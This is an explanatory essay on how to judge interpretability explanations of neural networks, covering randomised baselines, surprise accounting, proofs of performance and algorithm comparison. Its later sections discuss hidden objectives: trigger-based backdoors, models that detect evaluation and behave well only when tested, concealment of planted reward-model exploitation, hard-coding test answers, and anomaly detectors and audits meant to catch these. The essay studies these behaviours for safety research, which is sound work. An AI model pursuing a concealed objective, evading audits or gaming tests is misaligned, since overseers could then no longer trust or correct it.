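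A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* argued that separate rules may be close to the best that the network's design allows. A transformer applies the same weights to every move in the list, but has no built-in way to do the same for every square of the Othello board, so it may need a separate copy of the flipping rule for each place and direction. If the copies all follow one pattern and cover every case, a short description of that pattern describes the whole collection, and it is reasonable to call the collection the general procedure written out in full. Rare positions would test whether the copies cover every case. A network with a complete set should correctly flip a run of six discs along an edge, even if it seldom saw one in training, while a network with rules only for common patterns should make mistakes there.

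Two tests could distinguish between the explanations of the planetary network. A set of rules tied to familiar orbits should fail on an ellipse much more elongated than any in the training data, while a network that fits ellipses might continue it correctly. A researcher could tell ellipse-fitting from Newton's method by simulating a collision that knocks a planet onto a new orbit. Newton's method needs only two positions after the collision to predict the next one. A network that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would keep making errors until none of those positions came from before the collision.

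## Measuring how much an explanation says about the network

The collision test could distinguish the two accounts of the planetary network because they predict different results, but someone has to think of both accounts first. Researchers have also proposed measures that don't depend on having a rival explanation. Some compare the network with randomised copies, and others require an explanation to account for how often the network is right.

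### Comparison with randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The usual analysis at the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Some places matched by chance because the analysis tested many of them without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, compares this result with the plausible explanations that interpretability methods produce for random networks. For example, Heap and colleagues found such explanations with sparse autoencoders, and Sutter and colleagues found them with alignment maps.

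Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about a network. Before judging one, a researcher has to make three choices. The query distribution sets which questions matter and how much. The hypothesis class is the set of explanations allowed, such as all linear probes or all circuits. The error measure, D, sets how bad a wrong answer is. The explanation's score is then

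average error = the average of D(network's answer, explanation's answer) over the questions.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fits this pattern. Each question is about what the network outputs after a swap, and the hypothesis class contains the possible places in the network for the algorithm's variables. Each wrong answer counts as an error of 1, and IIA is 1 minus the average error. For a probe, the questions involve no interventions.

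To find out whether a score means anything, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) ÷ (B + 1).

A small p means that random networks rarely score as well as the real one. If none of 20 random networks does, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Méloux and colleagues tried this with 100 random copies of BERT, an early language model. Their probes classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes for the real BERT did far better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes for the random copies at any layer. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers.

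These null results make the probe's success poor evidence that training added anything at that layer. BERT may still contain the information, since random layers can pass on what is already in the tokens. Training may also have added something, and for film reviews the difference from the random copies did grow in the later layers.

The meaning of a result also depends on which parts of the network the researcher randomises. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained token vectors of Pythia-160M and randomised only the layers after them. They then used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probe reached an R² of about 0.45 on the token vectors alone and about 0.38 after the last random layer. It did significantly better on the final layers of the trained model than on those of the randomised one. Both versions started from the same token vectors, so the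 difference must come from the layers after them.

These tests take little compute. They usually require no retraining, and some kinds of randomisation need only one run of the network. The models in these experiments were small, but the same procedure would work on larger ones.

A bigger limitation of comparing with randomised networks is that they usually can't do the task. Suppose a researcher scores the schoolbook account of addition by how often it matches a network's answers. The account might score 100% on the trained network and close to 0 on every random copy, so it would pass with the smallest possible p-value. It would get the same result if the trained network worked by rounding. The comparison can show that a score reflects something the network learned, but a task-only hypothesis can score well just because the network learned to give the right answers.

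The test also doesn't show whether another explanation would do equally well. In Méloux and colleagues' example, two units, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher sets one unit to 0, the other still produces the right output. "The network uses A" and "the network uses B" therefore both score perfectly, and neither is simpler than the other. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1 even though B is still 0, which rules out the explanation that mentions only B. Making the same change to B rules out the explanation that mentions only A.

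In a large network, researchers may not know which intervention would tell competing explanations apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same and seem identical until someone brings a magnet near them. They recommend that researchers state which explanations their evidence cannot distinguish.

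### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI alignment, also requires an explanation to let someone work out from the weights how often the network is right, without running it on examples and counting the correct answers. To test this idea, ARC released *AlgZoo* in January 2026, a collection of small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Three of them show how to measure an explanation by this standard.

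ARC measures surprise in bits. A yes-or-no check that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit, and a coincidence with a chance of 1 in 2¹¹ costs 11. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise in the facts the explanation relies on + surprise left in the accuracy once those facts are known.

ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select its weights. A task-only explanation fails because it relies on no facts about the weights, so the network's accuracy remains as surprising as before. A list of the network's answers to every possible input also fails, because every line is another fact to check.

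The smallest of the three networks has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which in this case is just the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a version with simpler weights that always gets this right. It has two hidden units, u and v, which both start at 0. After reading each number x, it computes

new u = max(0, −u + v + x)

new v = max(0, u − v − x).

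The score for the first position is u − v, and the score for the second is v − u. If the numbers are 5 and 3, then u = 5 and v = 0 after the first number, and u = 0 and v = 2 after the second. The first position scores −2 and the second scores 2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but they don't cancel as neatly. The second position's score minus the first's is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values depend on which of six regions the pair of numbers falls in. For the network to be right, this difference has to be positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is. ARC needed three kinds of check to show that it nearly always is:

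| Check on the trained weights | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights, and whether each of the 4 weights between hidden units is above or below 1 in size | 14 bits |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in 4 of the regions | 4 bits |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, in the 2 regions that contain equal numbers | about 22 bits |

The total is about 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. The network should make mistakes only when the two numbers are nearly equal, at a rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a few operations, while an equally good estimate from examples would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

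ARC's judgement that it fully understands this network is less exact than the arithmetic, because ARC did not measure how many bits of optimisation the training used. It thinks 40 bits is plausible, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal.

### The 432-parameter network

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so checking every region soon becomes impractical. For a network with 32 parameters, which takes three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. ARC believes it more or less understands that network, but it has not managed to explain one with 432 parameters, which takes ten numbers and finds the second-largest 95.3% of the time.

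Five of this network's 16 hidden units have fairly simple connections. One holds roughly the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Another holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, which in two cases leaves out one earlier number. Leaving a number out might help because the maximum of 5, 9 and 7 is 9, but without the 9 it is 7, the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand, with 22 hidden units that compute the maximum with each of the ten numbers left out. This network was right 99% of the time.

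Most of the trained network's other 11 units are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match most of its units to those in the hand-built version. The hand-built network's higher accuracy also suggests that the explanation is missing something. On at least 3.7% of sequences, the hand-built network is right and the trained one is wrong. The idea behind the hand-built network explains well how a network could find the second-largest number, but it doesn't explain the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

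Some readers of ARC's post have since made progress. In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model*, one commenter described four units with a formula based on the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The formula fitted the units' activations with an R² of 0.992, but the commenter called the explanation far from complete.

Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the hidden units' activations follow a spiral as the network reads the sequence, and that the output weights turn the angle into a position. A smaller adjustment indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any unit greatly reduced the network's accuracy. But when Keane set every number except the two largest to zero, the network was always right, so its mistakes apparently come from interference by the smaller numbers.

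A reply asked for an estimate of the accuracy made by deducing the relevant correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then showed how to reduce the network's steps to a single linear calculation, given which units are active at each step, but did not provide the estimate.

ARC has had more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents algorithms that calculate a random network's average output from its weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The algorithms approximate the activations with bell curves and track small departures from them. In a trained network, other departures can matter much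 more, and ARC is still looking for a way to identify the important ones. ARC and AIcrowd run a public contest to improve these algorithms, which also uses random networks.

Language models are much further off. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director says nobody can work out from GPT-5.6's mechanism how often it will solve simple maths problems. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. One of those goals is to handle models trained on real-world data, by separating what is learned about the environment in an explanation from what is tested about the computation. For example, a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" is right partly because of a fact about France, which no analysis of the model's weights could establish. Surprise accounting would need some way to avoid counting that fact against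 the explanation of the network.

### Proofs of performance

An explanation can also help prove that a network does well. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. Each one gives more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the number it attends to.

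Each proof consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a percentage, and a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy can't be lower. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of doing this. They looked at how close the guaranteed percentage came to the true accuracy, and at how many operations the program needed, which is a measure of the proof's length. These are averages for four of the proofs:

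| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| The separate paths through the network | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without a refinement for parts that barely vary | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The second proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on the simpler sequences that make up a longer mixture is also right on the mixture. The third proof groups together numbers well below the largest. The network pays little attention to these numbers, so allowing for their worst possible effect still leaves a fairly strong guarantee.

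The last two proofs are about equally long, but the refinement doubled the guarantee by using the fact that some parts of the network hardly change with certain inputs. Gross and colleagues also found that a simplified description of attention gave better guarantees for networks it fitted more closely, even when the proofs were the same length.

A hypothesis about the task alone would not shorten the proof, because someone who knew only that the network should return the largest number would still have to run it on every input. The guarantee alone does not measure understanding, since the proof that uses no knowledge of the network gives the best guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends the method for grading any mechanistic explanation, regardless of how researchers found it.

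The greatest difficulty is noise. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee useless. A guarantee can therefore be poor because the proof is overly cautious, even when the explanation is good. Wu and colleagues warned of this in their own proofs for networks that combine permutations. Another difficulty is that two different explanations might both lead to short proofs with good guarantees. So far, researchers have applied the method only to very small networks, and Gross and colleagues say that their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

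### Predicting a network's mistakes

A hypothesis that just restates the task matches 95.3% of the 432-parameter network's answers but none of its mistakes. Researchers can therefore remove that hypothesis's advantage by scoring hypotheses only on inputs the network gets wrong.

Some mistakes are still easy to guess without looking inside the network. For example, anyone might expect a network that compares two numbers to struggle when they are nearly equal. The rate of 1 in 13,000 would be much harder to guess, because it depends on how closely certain combinations of weights happen to agree.

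The proofs involved another prediction of this kind. Gross and colleagues saw from the weights that their networks copy large numbers reliably but may fail to copy numbers below about 7, although nothing about the task makes small numbers harder. This weakness should matter only when all four numbers are small, which happens in 7⁴ = 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences, or about 0.014%. The networks' average error rate was 0.08%, so even if the prediction is correct, most of the mistakes must have some other cause.

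Mistakes are easy to collect if a network makes many of them, but at a rate of 1 in 13,000, it takes about 130,000 runs to see ten. Researchers can test predictions about mistakes on a model of any size, but they have derived error rates from the weights only for tiny models. For larger models, a researcher might look for patterns in past mistakes and use them to predict new ones. The researcher would then know something about the network, but not necessarily the steps it follows. If a network makes no mistakes, researchers have to cause some by intervening, as in the earlier example where replacing the carry should change the network's answer to 47 + 38 from 85 to 75.

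### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can test a measure by applying it to networks whose algorithm they chose. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and the other two count to find duplicates. They turned each algorithm into a transformer using RASP, a programming language designed for this purpose. They produced 100 variants of each transformer, with different designs and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy was almost no help in telling the algorithms apart.

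Sun and Toneva used these networks to test a measure called congruity, which estimates whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. The method makes altered copies of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task. In each of n rounds, it asks whether the first network's activations are more like those of its own copy or those of the second network, and then asks the same about the second network. If s of the 2n answers favour a network's own copy,

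congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the two networks use the same algorithm, each should resemble the other as often as it resembles its own copy. About half of the answers then favour the copy, so s is about n and congruity is about 1. If every answer favours the copy, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. This is better evidence than a comparison with random networks, because all of these networks do the task. The same collection could test other methods. If a method gave all six algorithms a high score on a single network, it would be measuring the task.

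Sun and Toneva also applied congruity to GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using sentences such as the one about John giving Mary a drink. Earlier studies had found that the two families process such sentences differently. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between them. Two Pythia models were more like certain GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not explain why.

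Nobody knows for certain which algorithms these language models use, so the comparison is only as reliable as the earlier studies. Researchers also have to choose a circuit before they can determine which parts don't matter, and Mahale's results for GPT-2 small suggest that this choice could affect the outcome. Even a correct result would show only that two models work alike, so if researchers had misunderstood the smaller model, they would carry their mistake over to the larger one.

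Another approach is to start with a known algorithm and limit how far training can move the network away from it. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often design a network to resemble an algorithm, then train it freely. The trained weights may not carry out that algorithm, even if it still describes the design. They call this mismatch the algorithmic alignment gap. A description that would fit the same design with any weights is much like a task-only hypothesis, because someone could have written it before training.

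Zhang and colleagues study networks that recognise textures in photographs. They choose the starting weights so that the network exactly computes known statistics, which summarise the detail in a picture at different scales and orientations. They then train it on real pictures while limiting R, how far the weights as a whole can move. Under certain conditions, they prove a limit on how much worse the network can do on new pictures than on the training ones. This limit grows in proportion to R and shrinks with the square root of the number of training pictures, so with four times as many pictures, the weights could move twice as far without changing the limit.

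The method requires a known algorithm that already does the task fairly well, which nobody has for most of what language models do. Zhang and colleagues say only that the trained network roughly keeps its original interpretation. The distance R is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, so changing a million weights by 0.001 each counts the same as changing one weight from 0 to 1. That one change could connect a previously unused unit to the output. So researchers would still have to test the trained network, for instance by changing the statistics it is supposed to compute and checking whether its answers change as the algorithm predicts.

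## Why an explanation of the task cannot rule out a hidden objective

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour in some situations but does not show in ordinary use or testing. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. One might hope to rule this out with a high-scoring explanation of how the model does its task. A task-only hypothesis cannot do so, for the following reasons:

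1. On the inputs that researchers examine, a model with a hidden objective can behave almost exactly like a model without one.
2. A task-only hypothesis gets almost the same score for both models.
3. If a result is equally likely with and without a hidden objective, it is no evidence either way.

The high score is therefore not evidence that the hidden objective is absent. The second premise follows almost directly from the definition of a task-only hypothesis, and the third is the rule used to update the odds in the addition example. The first is a claim about what networks can do, so it needs supporting examples.

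### An agent that learned to go right

The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it and carried on to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

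On the training levels, "the agent goes to the coin", "it goes right" and "it goes to the wall" all predict the same successful runs. Langosco and colleagues tested the third explanation separately by building levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the part of the system that estimates future reward during training gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from those estimates would have got it wrong.

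Even the right test can be hard to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline that only moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference may mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not that it was partly pursuing coins.

### A network that almost always outputs 0

In CoinRun, the wrong goal drove everything the agent did, but a hidden objective could also be an extra rule that hardly ever applies. Jane Street, a trading firm, published a puzzle network with such a rule, gave people all the weights, and asked them to work out what the network did. It takes a piece of text and outputs 0 for almost anything they might type, so the hypothesis "it always outputs 0" would score almost perfectly on any ordinary test.

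In fact, the network computes an MD5 hash, a standard way of scrambling text into a 16-byte number that is hard to reverse. It then compares each byte v with a stored byte x by computing

max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 × max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1).

This equals 1 if the bytes match and 0 if they don't. For example, if v is 5 more than x, it gives 4 − 10 + 6 = 0. The last layer adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is above 0 only if every byte matches. If we treat hashes as random numbers, an arbitrary text has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing, or about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸.

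Jane Street designed these weights by hand, so the network supports the first premise only as a claim about what is possible. It is not evidence that ordinary training would produce anything similar.

### How often random tests find a rare behaviour

Most hidden objectives would presumably be less rare than that. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n random tests is

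1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a behaviour that occurs on one input in a million, this gives:

| Random tests | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |

A model that answers a billion queries would show the behaviour about a thousand times, yet the hypothesis that it simply does its task would be right 99.9999% of the time.

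These figures also show that clean tests give some evidence that the behaviour is absent. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that it exists. A million tests without an incident should lower that to about 4%, because a clean run that long has a 37% chance of happening if the behaviour exists and is certain if it doesn't. A hundred thousand clean tests would only lower it to 9%. But all of this evidence comes from counting outputs, and adding a task-only explanation of those outputs would tell the researcher nothing more about whether the behaviour exists.

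David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, points out in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025) that 10,000 tests without a failure cannot distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a trillion. One response is to extrapolate from the tests, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) does. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then uses the trend among these probabilities to predict bad responses over a much larger number of queries. This could work well for failures that become gradually more likely as queries get stranger. It would probably miss an objective with a sharp trigger, since every test query could have practically zero probability of producing a bad response.

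The calculation also assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs the model will meet in use. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Today's tests might never contain that trigger, but from 2032 most inputs could. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them is even harder to catch, because running more tests doesn't help. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that if a model can detect evaluation, different underlying objectives may produce the same behaviour on any behavioural test.

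### What a score of 99% leaves out

An explanation can recover 99% of a network's performance and still miss a rule that the network applies only to rare inputs. Suppose the network's loss is 2, and shuffling the labels raises it to 6. An explanation that recovers 99% of that difference has a loss of 2.04. Suppose also that the network has a special rule for one input in a million, and that omitting the rule from the explanation adds 10 to the loss on each of those inputs. This raises the average loss by only 0.00001, so the explanation could omit 4,000 such rules and still recover 99%. An explanation that recovered 99.9% could still omit 400. If the test inputs never trigger the rule, an explanation could recover 100% without mentioning it.

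The missing 1% may just as well be harmless noise, as Redwood Research argued about causal scrubbing. The score is an average over inputs, but the severity of the exceptions is what matters here. CoinRun raises a further difficulty, because the agent's hidden goal was not in the unexplained part. The explanation "it goes to the coin" could account for all of the agent's success on the training levels and still be wrong about its goal.

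Tools for finding features have the same weakness. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that if catastrophic inputs are rare, the data used to train a sparse autoencoder will probably contain none, so the autoencoder may not learn the features that matter on those inputs. Even a method that could calculate its loss over all inputs might leave out a feature for "lethality", because that feature would be almost useless for describing typical behaviour.

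### Traces inside the network

If two networks with the same design behave differently on any input, their weights must differ somewhere. A second objective must therefore leave traces in the weights. That is a reason to examine the network, which a task-only hypothesis doesn't require anyone to do.

Scrambling a network's weights could also hide traces of an objective. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody could feasibly learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch structure form during training. This is a worst case, and nothing suggests that ordinary training scrambles weights so thoroughly.

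A more hopeful version of the objection is that researchers could become suspicious long before they understood everything. The student who solved Jane Street's puzzle, identified only as Alex, could tell from the last two layers that the network was comparing something with a stored number. This showed that "always 0" was an inadequate explanation, although he did not know what input would pass. Understanding the rest took much longer. He simplified the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and still could not solve it by computer. Eventually he noticed 32 repeated blocks of computation, guessed that they might be a hash function, and found that MD5 matched the values in the second-to-last layer.

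Alex also found that the network gets MD5 wrong for texts longer than 32 characters. Its designers had not known about this bug, so even their account of the network failed on unusual inputs. Understanding the algorithm did not reveal the trigger. Alex found it by trying pairs of English words, which worked because the designers had deliberately chosen an easy phrase.

ARC similarly argues that researchers could distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one without knowing an exact failure rate. They would only need to notice that the model might deliberately cause harm under some conditions, so they could learn that a trigger exists without finding it. This seems right, but it depends on the suspicious part standing out. Alex was looking at whole-number weights that someone had arranged by hand. In ARC's trained network with 432 parameters, most units remain unexplained, so an unexplained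 unit is not especially suspicious.

### Wider tests

Varying the inputs more would also help. In CoinRun, a single level with the coin in the middle can reveal the agent's objective. More varied training can even prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour when the coin's position changed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to pursue them anywhere.

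It is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Some triggers would go undetected no matter how varied the tests were. Matolcsi recounts an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number chosen because it is very hard to factor. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, but testers could not include them in a test without first finding them. More varied tests therefore weaken the first premise for objectives like the CoinRun agent's, but do little against a trigger that someone, or the model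 itself, has chosen to be hard to find.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

If researchers can't find the trigger in advance, they might still recognise it when it appears in an input. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposed a way to do this, called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers first explain how a model produces its normal behaviour on trusted inputs. They then check each new input and flag it if that explanation doesn't account for what the model does on it.

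In ARC's example, a model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. On the trusted inputs, the model predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond stays where it is. Later, a robber swaps it for a perfect-looking fake. The model predicts the same pictures but reaches them through different steps, because its prediction now depends on the fake. A detector could flag this change even if nobody had thought of fakes.

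ARC distinguishes this kind of explanation from a "teleological" one, in which the model predicts a diamond because training made its predictions match reality. The teleological explanation covers only the task, and it would not help detect the robbery. The cameras will still show a diamond afterward, so the model is still doing its task when it predicts one.

ARC suggested testing detectors on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has trained a model to show only after a particular trigger. It expected detecting a backdoor as it activates to be much easier than finding one without seeing the trigger, since the detector only has to recognise the trigger when it appears. But nobody has yet turned the broader proposal into a precise mathematical conjecture, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes it as mostly on hold.

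Other researchers have built detectors that don't need a full explanation. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each input changes. Inputs that rely on the same mechanism should have losses that rise and fall together, so an input is suspicious if its loss doesn't move with those of the trusted inputs. The table compares this method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. Each score is the chance that a detector ranks a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5.

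| Backdoor in a language model | Best of the four activation detectors | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| The same tag, after 4,096 examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to make activations look normal | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These results support the objection that a second mechanism leaves traces, at least once the trigger is present. The method performed worse on image classifiers when few training images contained the trigger. On a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1, its best version for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the training images had the trigger and 0.63 when 0.1% did. A backdoor that the network has barely learned also leaves less to defend against, which limits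 the possible score. An earlier study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), tested many detectors on models trained to answer differently depending on whether the prompt mentioned Alice or Bob. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

False alarms are another problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), Matolcsi imagines a robber attacking the vault with tiny robots and the AI defending it with tiny robots of its own. The diamond is safe, but not for the usual reason, and he worries that a detector would flag every case in which a robber brought an unfamiliar drill.

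Keenan and colleagues' method also needs trusted inputs on which both the model's output and its mechanism are normal. With a backdoor, researchers can use inputs without the trigger. But if a model behaves well in training only because this helps it gain power later, that motive already drives its behaviour on every trusted input. Matolcsi argues that when such a model turns on people, it may be acting for the same reason it behaved well before. ARC's proposal relies on the hope that the two behaviours would still have different mechanisms, for example because the model's answers would start to vary with its strategy instead of its beliefs about the world.

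The CoinRun agent is a simple case of the same difficulty. When it runs past a coin, it is still going right, as it did in training, so a detector that compares mechanisms might find nothing unusual. To learn the agent's goal from the training levels, researchers would have to work out what inside the agent makes it go right and whether the coin affects that behavior.

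## What audits of models with planted objectives show

Researchers can practise finding hidden objectives by playing an auditing game. One group trains a model to have an objective and conceal it, and another group investigates the model without knowing the objective. The first group then grades the second group's answer against the objective it planted. Researchers can't grade an audit of an ordinary model this way because they don't know the right answer.

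### A model that exploits its graders

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Its hidden objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. Reward models can have biases that lead them to favour answers people would not prefer, and the researchers wanted a language model that would knowingly exploit those biases.

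*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model was trained. The first stage used synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

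Four teams investigated the model, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, which draws on interviews with two of the researchers. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the planted objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

One behavioural method of exposing the objective was to make the model write the user's next message. The model had learned to hide the objective when writing as the assistant but not when writing as the user, so these messages sometimes revealed it. Researchers also examined the model's internals, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find features related to the objective that were active even on innocuous questions.

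Since the winning teams had both the weights and the data, their success doesn't show how much the weights contributed. AI agents can help measure this because they can play the same game many times without remembering the solution. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning.

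However, evidence from inside the model was hard to separate from evidence in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the invented study. The SAE may therefore have served mainly as a complicated way to search those documents. An auditor could believe that the evidence came from inside the model when much of it came from the data.

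### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of models from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models with 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and in others with 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of good concealment or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

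The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It made ten guesses after each investigation and won if any of them matched the planted behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it won 35.5% of the time. The best additional tools were black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. In the most successful, a helper model wrote many varied pieces of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. White-box tools, which use a model's internals, did worse:

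| How the researchers trained the model | Average of five white-box tools | Text completion with a helper |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker training against confessing | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents, stronger training | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Conversations, weaker training | About the same as chat alone | A modest gain |
| Conversations, stronger training | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

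One white-box tool, which steered the model's activations in a direction meant to make the model more honest, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not exhibit, so the agent followed false leads.

White-box tools did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. But two of the black-box tools led to success in 15 of 16.

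The scores also depend on how well the agent uses what it finds. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE returned features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence, and Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models.

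Planted behaviours may not resemble the ones that researchers worry about. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four white-box techniques and found that how easily they reveal a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training method. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts a model's weights before the planting from its weights afterwards, and finds that the change in behaviour is concentrated in a single dominant direction of the difference. An objective that developed gradually during ordinary training might not be so concentrated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore considers it unclear whether tools that help in these audits would also help with behaviours that arise naturally.

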